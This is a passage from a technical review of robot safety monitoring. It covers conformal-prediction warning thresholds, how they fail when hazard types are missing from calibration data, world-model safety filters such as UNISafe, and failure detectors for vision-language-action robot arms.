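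Their driver-warning experiments used recorded traffic from the nuScenes dataset, collected in Boston and Singapore, and a larger dataset from the company Lyft. A published forecasting model predicted the movements of nearby vehicles, and the danger score depended on how close they would come, with vehicles in the direction of travel counting as closer. The researchers drew only one trajectory from each scene because trajectories from the same scene are related. nuScenes supplied 50 to 70 hazards for calibration, and the Lyft dataset supplied about 50. Over 100 random splits, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit on both datasets, and the false alarm rate on nuScenes was generally well below 1%.

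In the other, harder experiment, a neural network estimated whether a robot gripper would pick up a simulated object, and the system had to warn of failures. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With the limit at 10%, it missed 10% of failures and false alarms fell to 4%. When the researchers added random noise to the network's estimates, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but false alarms increased.

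### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Luo and colleagues assume that someone can define danger precisely, for instance as a minimum distance. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, instead have a person watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The state at which the person stops it becomes a recorded hazard. The classifier then compares each new state with the recorded ones:

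danger distance = distance to the nearest recorded hazard − distance to the nearest recorded safe state

A small or negative value means the state resembles a hazard more than it resembles normal operation, so the alarm sounds when the value is at or below a cutoff.

To find the cutoff, the researchers calculate the danger distance of each recorded hazard, leaving that hazard itself out of the comparison. With 25 hazards and a 20% target, the cutoff is the 21st smallest of the 25 values. Feldman and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even though the same hazards are used for training and calibration. Such reuse normally invalidates the guarantee, because a model tends to do better on examples it has already seen. A strict comparison would also count the new state as a possible neighbour of each recorded hazard, which could only shorten the distances. Leaving it out therefore either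 raises the cutoff or leaves it unchanged, which may add false alarms but keeps the miss rate within the target.

Because this reuse leaves all 25 hazards available for calibration, the lowest target the method can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. The researchers also tested ordinary classifiers, training them on 15 of the hazards and calibrating them on the other 10, which raised the lowest possible target to 1/11, or 9.1%. A random forest that corrected for class imbalance still separated safe from unsafe flights about as well as the nearest-neighbour method, while neural networks and support vector machines did worse.

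The main tests used a simulated quadcopter whose planner did not know about four pillars in the room. The quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. With a warning system based on 25 crashes and a target miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision, although the alarm often cut the flight short. The researchers then repeated the procedure 20 times, with 500 test flights each. The share of flights that crashed without triggering an alarm stayed at or below the target miss rate times the crash rate.

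They also tested the method on camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights toward a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. After calibration on 30 of the stopped flights, the system kept its average rate of missed hazards below the target with each of four ways of compressing the images. Simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than a large pretrained image model. Because one person judged which flights were unsafe, the guarantee does not cover dangers that person failed to notice.

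*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to warn test pilots 0.25 seconds before an aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. The adapted method, calibrated on 50 simulated violations, also kept its average miss rate below the target. A score based directly on the known acceleration limit gave fewer false alarms than the nearest-neighbour score, so the more general nearest-neighbour approach is most useful where nobody can specify the limit.

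### When new hazards differ from the recorded ones

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 30 recorded hazards and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable. In the experiments described so far, calibration and test hazards came from the same source by design. Luo and colleagues pooled and shuffled their data before splitting it, and the quadcopter simulator generated both sets of flights under the same conditions. These experiments check the mathematics but cannot show whether real hazards will resemble the recorded ones.

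A hazard type may be absent from the calibration set by chance. If mixing bleach with ammonia makes up 1% of the kitchen robot's hazards, a random sample of 30 hazards will not include it 74% of the time. The 3.2% average already accounts for these chance omissions. The bound fails when the type is absent because of how the engineers collected the data, for example because nobody was willing to stage it.

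Suppose the 30 calibration hazards come from kitchens without cleaning chemicals, and at the resulting threshold the classifier misses an average of 3.2% of hazards like these but 95% of chemical hazards. If chemicals make up a share π of the hazards the robot encounters in use, the true average miss rate is (1 − π) × 3.2% + π × 95%.

| Chemicals as a share of hazards in use | Promised average miss rate | True average miss rate |
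|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 21.6% |

The engineers could not detect the problem from their records. They chose the threshold so that all 30 calibration hazards would score at or above it. Another test on hazards from the same kitchens would again show a miss rate of about 3.2% on average, and the false alarm rate would not change.

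Feldman and colleagues tested this by varying how often their simulated quadcopter started on each side of the room, which changed the pillars it tended to hit. They calibrated the warning system on 25 crashes, with a target miss rate of 5%. When all the calibration crashes came from flights that started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply past 5% as starts on the other side became more common. When a quarter of the calibration flights had started on the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mix they tried. In this experiment, changing the mix of hazard types therefore did little harm as long as the calibration data included examples of each type.

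They give a formula for the worst case under any change in the mix. The limit is simpler when one type is completely absent from the data. The guarantee still holds for the other types, and at worst the system misses every hazard of the absent type, so the average miss rate is at most (1 − π)ε + π, where ε is the target miss rate and π is the absent type's share of hazards. With a 5% target and a quarter of the hazards of an absent type, that is about 29%. Engineers need to know π to calculate this limit, but they have no recorded hazards of that type.

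A robot's response to the alarm can also change the mix of situations it encounters. In one experiment, Feldman and colleagues made the planner avoid every region where the alarm would sound. The collision rate fell only from 52% to 32%, because the remaining crashes moved to the corners of the pillars, outside the alarm region. Another method followed the original planner until it predicted an alarm, then steered toward a recorded safe flight. This kept the original mix of situations until the alarm, and the collision rate fell to 14%.

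Medical data shows how large the loss can be. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for predicting chronic kidney disease. The models used conformal prediction to give a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Four of the five met this target on test patients from the original dataset. On a second group of patients, the sets contained the right diagnosis only 21 to 25% of the time.

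### Separate thresholds for each hazard type

Even when the mix of hazards is unchanged, the guarantee covers only the average miss rate across all hazards. A classifier with an average miss rate of 3.2% could miss every hazard of a type that makes up 3% of the total. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured this effect with two camera-based detectors. Both met a 5% target overall, averaged over 200 random splits of the test images, but they missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke.

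| Type of image | Missed by YOLOv8n | Missed by YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Fire only | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Smoke only | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| All hazards | 4.8% | 4.9% |

Smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so an early warning would help most on these images. Lowering the overall target could catch more of them, but it would also cause many more false alarms. Moving from a 5% to a 1% target raised the false alarm rate from 1.2–3.0% to 6.7–21.9% across the detectors and scoring rules in the study. Some of the missed images had a score of zero, so no threshold could catch them without setting off the alarm for every image.

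A more direct remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each type of hazard, using only examples of that type. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that this gives an exact guarantee for each group if the groups do not overlap. The robot can't tell in advance which type of hazard it is facing, so it has to sound the alarm whenever the score reaches the threshold for any type. If the classifier produces a single danger score, the alarm therefore sounds at the lowest threshold, and the type that is hardest to detect determines the overall false alarm rate.

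The number of hazard examples needed also grows with the number of hazard types. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples of each type, so ten types require at least 190. When a type has too few examples, the usual rule, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) describes it, is to set a threshold that excludes nothing. A warning system that followed this rule would always sound the alarm.

*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) describes a way to estimate thresholds for classes without calibration examples. The method uses the trained classifier's representation of each class to predict how far that class's threshold should differ from the shared one. On 300 ImageNet classes whose calibration examples had been removed, it raised the worst class's coverage (the share of cases in which the predicted set of labels contained the right one) by 5.8 percentage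 points, which was 42% of the gain available to a method that had access to the test labels. The classifier had trained on all of these classes, so the approach could help with a hazard type whose few examples all went into training, but not with one that nobody has recorded. The paper also reports that at least about 35 test examples per class are needed to demonstrate that any method improves the worst class's coverage.

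If new types of hazard keep appearing, engineers can at least allow for them. In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary conformal prediction can fall short of its target coverage by up to the probability that the next example belongs to a new class. They estimate that probability from the number of classes seen exactly once. The estimate is valid only if the recorded examples are a fair sample of future ones, so it cannot account for types that the collection method excludes.

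### Adjusting for a known or a continuing change

When engineers know how the mix of hazards has changed, they can weight the calibration examples to match. Each example gets a weight equal to its hazard type's share in use divided by that type's share in the calibration data, and engineers set the threshold using the weighted scores. Suppose that 27 of the 30 calibration examples are plastic on the stove and 3 are blankets on heaters, but the robot moves to a home where each type makes up half of the hazards. Each blanket example gets a weight of 5, and each plastic example a weight of about 0.56. By the usual formula, the effective sample size is then only about 11, because 3 blanket examples have to represent half of the hazards.

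*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses the more general version, in which the weights depend on the classifier's inputs rather than on named types. Engineers then need the ratio of how common each kind of input is in use to how common it is in the calibration data. If a type is missing from the calibration data, the denominator is zero and, as in training, there is no example to weight.

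Online adjustment does not require anyone to know the change in advance. The system updates its working target after each hazard:

new working target = old working target + γ × (ε − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the system missed the hazard and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a small step size. With ε = 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working target by 0.95 percentage points, which lowers the alarm threshold. Each catch raises the target by 0.05 points, so 19 catches offset one miss. Over a long run, these adjustments pull the miss rate toward 5% even if the mix of hazards keeps changing.

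Feedback is hard to get for a robot's warning system. The system can learn from a missed hazard only after someone discovers the miss, often because harm has occurred, so it learns slowly when hazards are rare. Warnings are also hard to score because, when the robot stops, nobody sees whether continuing would have caused harm. A caught hazard can therefore look the same as a false alarm.

Feldman and colleagues also suggest using new hazards to detect whether the source of hazards has changed. Each new hazard gets a value between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the recorded hazards, and a statistical test on the sequence of values can reveal a change. Engineers can then treat the new hazards as a separate group with its own threshold. However, the robot has already met hazards of the new type by then, probably without a warning.

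## Robot safety filters and the failures missing from their data

A safety filter must detect danger, as a warning system does, and also choose a safer action. To do that it has to predict where each action leads, and many recent filters use a world model for these predictions. If a failure is missing from the recorded data, the filter does not recognise it, and the world model makes wrong predictions about the actions that lead to it. Treating uncertain predictions as dangerous prevented many of these failures in simulation and on a real robot arm, but it also left more tasks unfinished.

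### How a filter uses a world model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) starts from an existing filter design. In that design, a world model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A failure classifier gives each latent state a margin, which is negative if a failure, such as the collapse of a tower of blocks, has occurred.

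The margin alone comes too late. A car speeding toward a wall has not crashed yet, but it may no longer be able to avoid the crash. The filter therefore also learns a safety value:

value now = min(margin now, highest value of the next state over all possible actions)

A state's value is negative if the robot can no longer avoid failure and positive if some sequence of actions still avoids it. The formula makes the current value negative if every action leads to a state with a negative value, so the current value reflects future failures. The fallback action is the one that leads to the state with the highest value.

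In use, a controller or a human operator proposes an action, and the world model predicts the state it leads to. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action; otherwise it carries out the filter's fallback action. The filter learns its values and fallback actions entirely from the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to crash during training, but any error in the world model can end up in the filter.

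### Why a gap does harm twice

Seo and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data never showed the car entering the rectangle. When the researchers had the world model predict a drive into it, the predicted car jumped out of the rectangle to a safe position. The failure classifier had no example of this failure, and even a perfect classifier would soon have labeled the predicted car safe because of the jump.

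Such jumps can also make a known failure look avoidable, because the robot appears to have an escape route through unfamiliar situations. The fallback makes this worse because it looks for the action with the highest value, and so favours actions whose outcomes the world model wrongly predicts to be good.

Keswani and colleagues face the same problem in a system that learns only from recorded data. Their "hazard critic" estimates the worst violation that will follow each action. A search over all possible actions would find some whose danger the critic underestimates, so they train it to compare only actions like those in the data. This keeps the estimates closer to the evidence but adds no information about failures missing from the data.

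### Disagreement as a sign of danger

Seo and colleagues call their own remedy UNISafe. It counts a very uncertain prediction as a failure. They train five or ten small networks on the same data, each from a different random starting point, to predict the next latent state as a probability distribution. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ where they had little. The filter calculates

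disagreement = spread of the combined prediction − average spread of the individual predictions

where spread is a form of entropy. The subtraction removes randomness that more data would not reduce. If a block could fall either way and every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and the disagreement is zero. If each network predicts a narrow but different outcome, the disagreement is large.

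UNISafe then replaces the failure margin with

new margin = min(failure margin, κ × (threshold − disagreement))

where κ is a positive constant. Any step with disagreement above the threshold now has a negative margin, just like a recorded failure. Because the safety value carries negative margins back in time, the filter steers the robot away before it reaches the unfamiliar situation. If even the fallback action has too much disagreement, the robot can stop and ask a person for help.

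In one test with the simulated car, the failures were entirely missing from the data. The researchers trained the filter on 1,000 safe runs, none of which entered the two forbidden strips at opposite edges of the map. It flagged 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. (The published table counts safe states as positives, so the 95% appears there as a true negative rate.)

The result depended heavily on the threshold. Loosening it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states flagged from 95% to 43% and raised the share of safe states accepted only to 98%. Tightening it by the same amount raised the share of unsafe states flagged to 96% and lowered the share of safe states accepted to 85%. A team with no recorded failures could not make this comparison and might not notice that its threshold was too loose.

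How many unsafe states a filter flags also depends on what it checks for familiarity. Checking only the predicted state flagged 56% of them, while checking the state and the action together flagged 87%. The state-only check misses cases where the model wrongly predicts that the car jumps to safety, because the predicted state is itself familiar.

### How many recorded failures make the signal unnecessary

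Seo and colleagues also varied the number of failures in the data. The car now had to avoid a circular obstacle. The data contained 1,000 expert runs, in which the car always stayed far enough away to avoid hitting the obstacle, and a varying number of random runs, in some of which the car hit it. The table gives each filter's balanced accuracy on safe and unsafe states.

| Random runs added | Failures as a share of the data | Ordinary filter | UNISafe |
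|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without recorded failures, the ordinary filter did no better than chance. Adding ten random runs improved it greatly, and with 500, UNISafe no longer had an advantage. The ensemble is therefore most useful when failures are scarce. The ordinary filter's drop in performance at 100 random runs suggests that results also vary each time a filter is trained.

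The researchers gave UNISafe extra information in this experiment. The car could escape the obstacle by driving off the edge of the map, which was safe but unfamiliar. To keep the filter from blocking this escape, they tracked the car's true position and switched off the penalty outside the map. A robot in a real building doesn't have this information about which unfamiliar places are harmless.

### Pulling blocks from a stack

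In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The training data consisted of 3,000 safe and unsafe runs by a controller that had learned the task through trial and error. Seo and colleagues tested the filters on this controller and on another that imitates successful runs, first with the usual blocks and then with blocks that varied in size, weight and friction.

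| Controller and blocks | Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error, usual blocks | None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| | Ordinary | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Trial and error, varied blocks | None | 48% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| | Ordinary | 51% | 49% | 0% | 16% |
| | UNISafe | 64% | 22% | 14% | 40% |
| Imitation, usual blocks | None | 52% | 44% | 4% | 0% |
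| | Ordinary | 42% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| Imitation, varied blocks | None | 17% | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| | Ordinary | 18% | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| | UNISafe | 38% | 31% | 31% | 22% |

With the imitation controller, failures were more common with the ordinary filter than with no filter. The world model was trained on the other controller's runs, and its prediction error on the usual blocks was about 50% higher with the imitation controller. The fallback probably chose actions whose outcomes the model predicted incorrectly, as in the car example.

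Recorded failures also helped. With the first controller and the usual blocks, a filter that was trained only on successes and treated everything unfamiliar as dangerous failed in 28% of runs. UNISafe, which used both known failures and disagreement, failed in 20%.

### The Jenga test and what its calibration covers

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The training data contained 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. The researchers then replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and allowed a filter to intervene. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

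The ordinary filter's safety values were too high, so the researchers raised its intervention threshold to 0.2, compared with 0.05 for UNISafe, to make it intervene sooner. Even with this advantage, it intervened too late.

The replays have other limitations. Four collapses in 50 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 19% for the true rate. All 50 replayed runs had originally failed, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good run. The researchers don't report separate results for collapses that resembled the 90 recorded failures and for new kinds. The tower also started in essentially the same arrangement every time.

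UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, using familiar runs rather than hazards for calibration. For Jenga, the researchers held out 30 runs, found the disagreement level that 90% of the steps in each run stayed below, and set the threshold at the 28th smallest of these levels. A new run from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold in no more than 10% of its steps.

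This limits false alarms on familiar data but does not bound missed failures. If all the networks in the ensemble were identical, their disagreement would always be zero. No familiar step would exceed the threshold, so the guarantee would hold, but the ensemble would never detect anything. The allowance of 10% of steps was a practical choice, because Seo and colleagues found that requiring every step of a familiar run to stay below the threshold made the threshold so loose that the filter missed many unfamiliar steps.

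### Measuring false-safe predictions in simulation

When researchers know a robot's equations of motion, they can calculate or approximate its true safe set, the states from which it can still avoid failure, and compare a filter's predictions with it. Seo and colleagues did this on a grid for the simulated car, which has three state variables. With 100 points per variable, a three-variable grid has a million points, but a 13-variable grid would have 10²⁶.

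Derajić replaces the grid with a search that works for systems with up to 13 state variables. The search applies to robots whose rate of motion depends linearly on their controls. For these robots, an extreme control, such as full braking or full left steering, is among the best choices at every moment. The search therefore tries only sequences of extreme controls, and the safety values it finds become training labels.

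*VertexCBF* (2026) uses the same kind of search and shows how much the training labels matter. A model trained only to satisfy the equation for a correct safety value did well on some simple systems but failed completely on several others. Adding labels from simulations that sampled the full range of controls often lowered the false-safe rate (the share of predicted-safe states that end in failure). But these labels tended to make the model too cautious or ineffective, probably because random sampling can miss the one sharp manoeuvre that avoids a crash. Labels from simulations that sampled extreme controls generally gave low false-safe rates without these problems.

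A low average false-safe rate can still leave out failed models. Some training runs in *VertexCBF* produced a model that classified no state as safe. The false-safe rate is undefined for such a model, so *VertexCBF* excludes those runs from the average and counts them as zero in a separate measure of how much of the safe region the model finds.

The choice of test states also changes the measured rate. *Contract2Reach* (2026) tests on a million randomly chosen starting states but warns that few of them lie near the edge of the safe set, where the filter's decisions matter most. Suppose 5% of the states a model classifies as safe are near this edge, and 20% of those are unsafe. If the model is right everywhere else, its false-safe rate is 1%. If half of the states classified as safe were near the edge, the same model's rate would be 10%.

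Seo and colleagues trained the filters for a simulated car with 50 random runs, then tested their fallback actions from about 10,000 safe starting states. The car stayed safe from 98% of them with the ordinary filter and 97% with UNISafe. But UNISafe did better from the 181 starts in which the car faced the obstacle, keeping it safe in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the ordinary filter.

Simulated runs also mix classification errors with control errors, because the robot may fail from a safe state if its fallback action is poor. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which DeepReach, an established method, had to cover an area 8.6 times as large with the same amount of training. Of the states it classified as safe, only 0.7% lay outside the reference safe set, but the robot collided from 13%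 when it followed DeepReach's fallback actions.

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) separates control errors from errors in the safety values by running its controller from 100,000 states that are safe by construction. The controller failed from 286 of them, about 0.3%. The paper concludes that its measured false-safe rate came mostly from mistakes in carrying out the manoeuvre over a long run rather than from badly overoptimistic safety values.

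Researchers can also make the model cautious by training it to underestimate the safety value, as in *ConDR* (2026). On a collision problem with three state variables, four of five training runs produced a model that classified no unsafe test states as safe. The method also misclassified a larger share of safe states as unsafe than any other method in the comparison.

### Adding data near the boundary

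A filter that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot use a simulator to get labels near the edge of the safe set. Keswani and colleagues say their hazard critic's accuracy depends on how well the data cover this region, and that poor coverage can lead to excessive caution or violations.

Researchers can generate the missing data in a simulator. In *Learning to Nudge*, Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for a robot arm that has to push through a crowd of bottles without tipping any more than 15 degrees. Their first dataset came from a simple controller that backed away whenever a bottle approached the limit. It contained 9.6 million examples, but few showed what happens close to the limit if the robot keeps going.

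The researchers then searched the data for states that the filter scored near zero, where its classification was least certain. They restarted the simulator from these states, had the robot take the actions the filter rated safest for up to four steps, and relabelled the states according to what happened. They then retrained the filter and repeated the process, for 47 batches in total.

The first filter was too cautious, and the robot often froze in dense clutter. With the retrained filter, the robot could get through and completed more tasks safely. The filter was trained with only four bottles but also worked in scenes with up to 40. With the larger of two safety margins, no bottle tilted past the limit in scenes with 4 or 10 bottles. In the failed runs, the largest tilt averaged 17.7 degrees with 20 bottles and 18.9 degrees with 40, only slightly over the limit.

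Jin and colleagues do not report how many unsafe states the filter called safe before and after retraining, so the experiment mainly shows a reduction in unnecessary caution. The same process can target missed hazards if researchers restart only from states the filter calls safe. Resampling near the 15-degree limit still cannot reveal leaks or breakage if the simulated bottles never leak or break.

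### What caution costs

In the block-pulling tests, UNISafe raised the share of successful runs in all four settings, so it prevented more failures than successes. But it also overrode 22 to 40% of the robot's steps, and about three in ten runs with the imitation controller ended unfinished. Both results give some support to the objection that a robot that refuses everything unfamiliar may be too cautious to be useful.

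How often the filter keeps the robot from finishing its task also depends on how it measures uncertainty. Seo and colleagues tried a measure that did not separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. With this measure, the trial-and-error controller and the usual blocks, the filter reduced failures to 18%, slightly lower than with UNISafe, but 28% of runs ended unfinished. Only 54% succeeded, fewer than with no filter.

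Safety filters sometimes reject safe actions even when those actions are familiar. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* examines filters that do this because their latent state does not distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. In its test, a ball moves through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block, and an action is hazardous if the ball touches the block or a wall.

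The researchers group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can catch the hazard only by refusing all ten. To catch every recorded hazard, such a filter must therefore refuse at least the safe actions counted in the overlap.

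They compared three sources for the latent state and calibrated a more detailed filter on each, with a target miss rate of 2%.

| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
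| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

In this maze, the ball reached 72% of the goals both without a filter and with the filter that used the separate encoder. Without a filter, 37% of runs ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The separate encoder's better latent state reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

The result also shows that adding examples of a hazard does not always make a filter detect it reliably. The block was visible in the images and present throughout the data, but the ordinary world model left it out of the latent state. Its filter met the 2% target overall because it caught most wall hazards, but it missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block.

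The experiment addresses only part of the objection. All its data came from the same maze, so it measures the effect of confusing familiar situations but not the effect of refusing unfamiliar ones. It also covers only one world model.

### Adapting to observed prediction errors

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) criticize UNISafe because its networks can make similar wrong predictions and because its caution can leave a robot stuck. To demonstrate the first problem, they added a slippery zone where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks had learned from the same normal runs, so their predictions were wrong in similar ways, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

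Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the robot observes next:

prediction error = distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new observation

The filter uses its recent prediction errors to set a radius around its next prediction. It then searches that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value and bases its decision on that value. Large errors widen the search and make the filter more cautious, while accurate predictions narrow the search again. The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

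The radius adjusts online, much like the alarm thresholds that adapt after each hazard. Feedback is easier to get here because every new camera image provides a prediction error, whether or not a failure follows. A separate calibration on complete runs limits how large the radius can become.

The next test used a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Changing the length of the world model's time step or delaying its images created prediction errors. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changes, but it repeatedly flagged the situation as unfamiliar and often stalled. The new method completed the most tasks and had far fewer failures than the ordinary filter, though it left more runs unfinished than it did under normal conditions.

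Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure because the robot can try again. This is reasonable for a robot arm working at a shelf, but less so for a vehicle that stops in traffic.

The real robot arm's task was to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. The researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings under each of three conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, both UNISafe and the new method prevented many of the failures, since the sudden movement was unlike the training data. When the images arrived late, each one still resembled the training data, and the best competing method prevented only half as many failures as the new one. The extra search took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the other filters, which was fast enough for this robot.

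The mathematical guarantee is weak. With the settings for the simulated arm and a run of 100 steps, the formula guarantees with 95% probability only that the prediction error will exceed the radius on no more than 47% of steps. The guarantee also assumes that runs in use resemble those in the calibration data, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. It covers only prediction errors, so it does not limit the share of failures that the filter misses.

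The method also cannot replace missing examples of a failure. It searches near the predicted state for dangers that the safety value already reflects, so it helps when the world model mispredicts how a known failure happens. The training data for both arm experiments included many failures (1,286 of 3,000 runs with the vase and 150 of 500 with the tomato). If the data had contained no examples of a falling vase, the search might find nothing dangerous nearby, however large the prediction error became.

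## Failure detectors for robot arms, tested on seen and unseen failures

A failure detector has a simpler job than a safety filter because it only raises an alarm, and a person or another program responds. Most recent detectors for robot arms monitor vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carries out some or all of it and then plans again. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks from their training but only 30 to 60% at new ones, so a detector is most needed on tasks it was not prepared for.

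In most of these studies, a failure is any attempt that does not complete its task. That includes dropping a cup, but also hovering harmlessly over the table until time runs out. The exception is WAtcher, whose labels record collisions, falls and similar events.

### What the detectors monitor

Some detectors use the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce an action. *SAFE* plots these numbers for the model π0-FAST and finds that failing runs of different tasks end up in the same region of the plot. In one run, the robot dropped a pot, and the activations, which had looked normal until then, moved into that region.

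Other detectors check whether successive actions are consistent. If the robot carries out only part of a chunk of planned actions, the rest overlaps with the next chunk, and large differences in the overlap mean that the model keeps changing its plan. A related approach has the model produce several plans for the same moment and measures how much they vary.

The last approach uses a separate vision-language model to judge from camera images whether the task is succeeding. This works with any robot because it needs no access to the model in control, but it is slow. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such model in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. It took 2.3 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, while their own detector, which uses activations, took a millisecond and reached 0.84.

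### Learning from labelled failures

To train SAFE, the researchers run the robot on several tasks, save the activations from the model's final layer at every step, and label each whole run a success or a failure. A small network then turns the activations at each step into a number between 0 and 1. In one of SAFE's two versions, these numbers add up over the run:

failure score at step t = sum of the numbers from step 1 to step t

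Training pushes this score towards its maximum, t, in failed runs and towards zero in successful ones. Because a running total tends to grow, the alarm threshold has to change over time as well:

threshold at step t = average score of successful runs at step t + a margin for that step

Conformal prediction sets the margins so that a new successful run has a chosen probability, such as 90%, of staying below the threshold throughout. Like other thresholds set on successful runs, this threshold limits false alarms but not misses.

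The researchers held out some tasks, such as three of the ten in the simulated benchmark LIBERO-10. This version of SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.81 on its training tasks and 0.78 on the held-out ones, across four combinations of robot model and benchmark.

If a robot drops a cup near the end of a run, labelling the whole run a failure also marks the correct movements before the drop as failures. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) therefore had people mark the moment a run went wrong. To save labour, they first trained the detector on rough automatic labels, based on how large the robot's movements were and how much successive plans disagreed. They then asked people to label only the 15% of runs on which this detector was least certain.

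With the robot model π0, FailureSpot's AUROC for whole runs was 0.86 on three seen tasks and 0.82 on seven unseen ones, compared with 0.78 and 0.68 for SAFE. With another model, OpenVLA, the same version of FailureSpot scored about 0.50 on both, no better than chance. The training set had only 90 runs per robot model. π0 failed in about 19% of its runs overall, so its training set probably contained fewer than 20 failures.

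Park and colleagues avoid the extra labelling. They train their detector so that the highest suspicion score in a failed run exceeds the highest in a successful one, whichever steps those scores come from. A second training term finds the point where a failed run's score jumps most and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. When they instead gave every step the label of its run, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points.

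### Learning from successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that a classifier trained on particular failures may not recognise others, and that collecting a comprehensive set is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. Failures varied even when one robot model did one simple task, putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various angles, or never left the table.

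Their detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. In its best-performing version, a network learns to convert observations from those runs into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. A familiar observation produces typical noise values z₁, z₂ and so on, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce values that are too large. The score is

unfamiliarity = z₁² + z₂² + …

FAIL-Detect then raises an alarm when this score exceeds a time-varying threshold of the same kind as SAFE's.

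The weakness of this method is that robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the arm could still clean up a spill with a green towel, although its training data contained only white and grey ones. *SAFE* makes this the main objection to such detectors, because general-purpose robots constantly meet new tasks that they may well complete. Conversely, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a robot can fail because its plans are inconsistent, even when nothing in the scene looks unusual.

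Several detectors therefore combine a measure of unfamiliarity with a measure of erratic behaviour. FIPER, the detector that did worse than a timer on the block-pushing task, measures how unfamiliar the observations are and how widely the model's sampled plans spread out. VLA-FAIL, which needs less computation, measures how far the activations are from those produced by the robot's training data and how much action chunks differ where they overlap. It raises an alarm if either value is too high.

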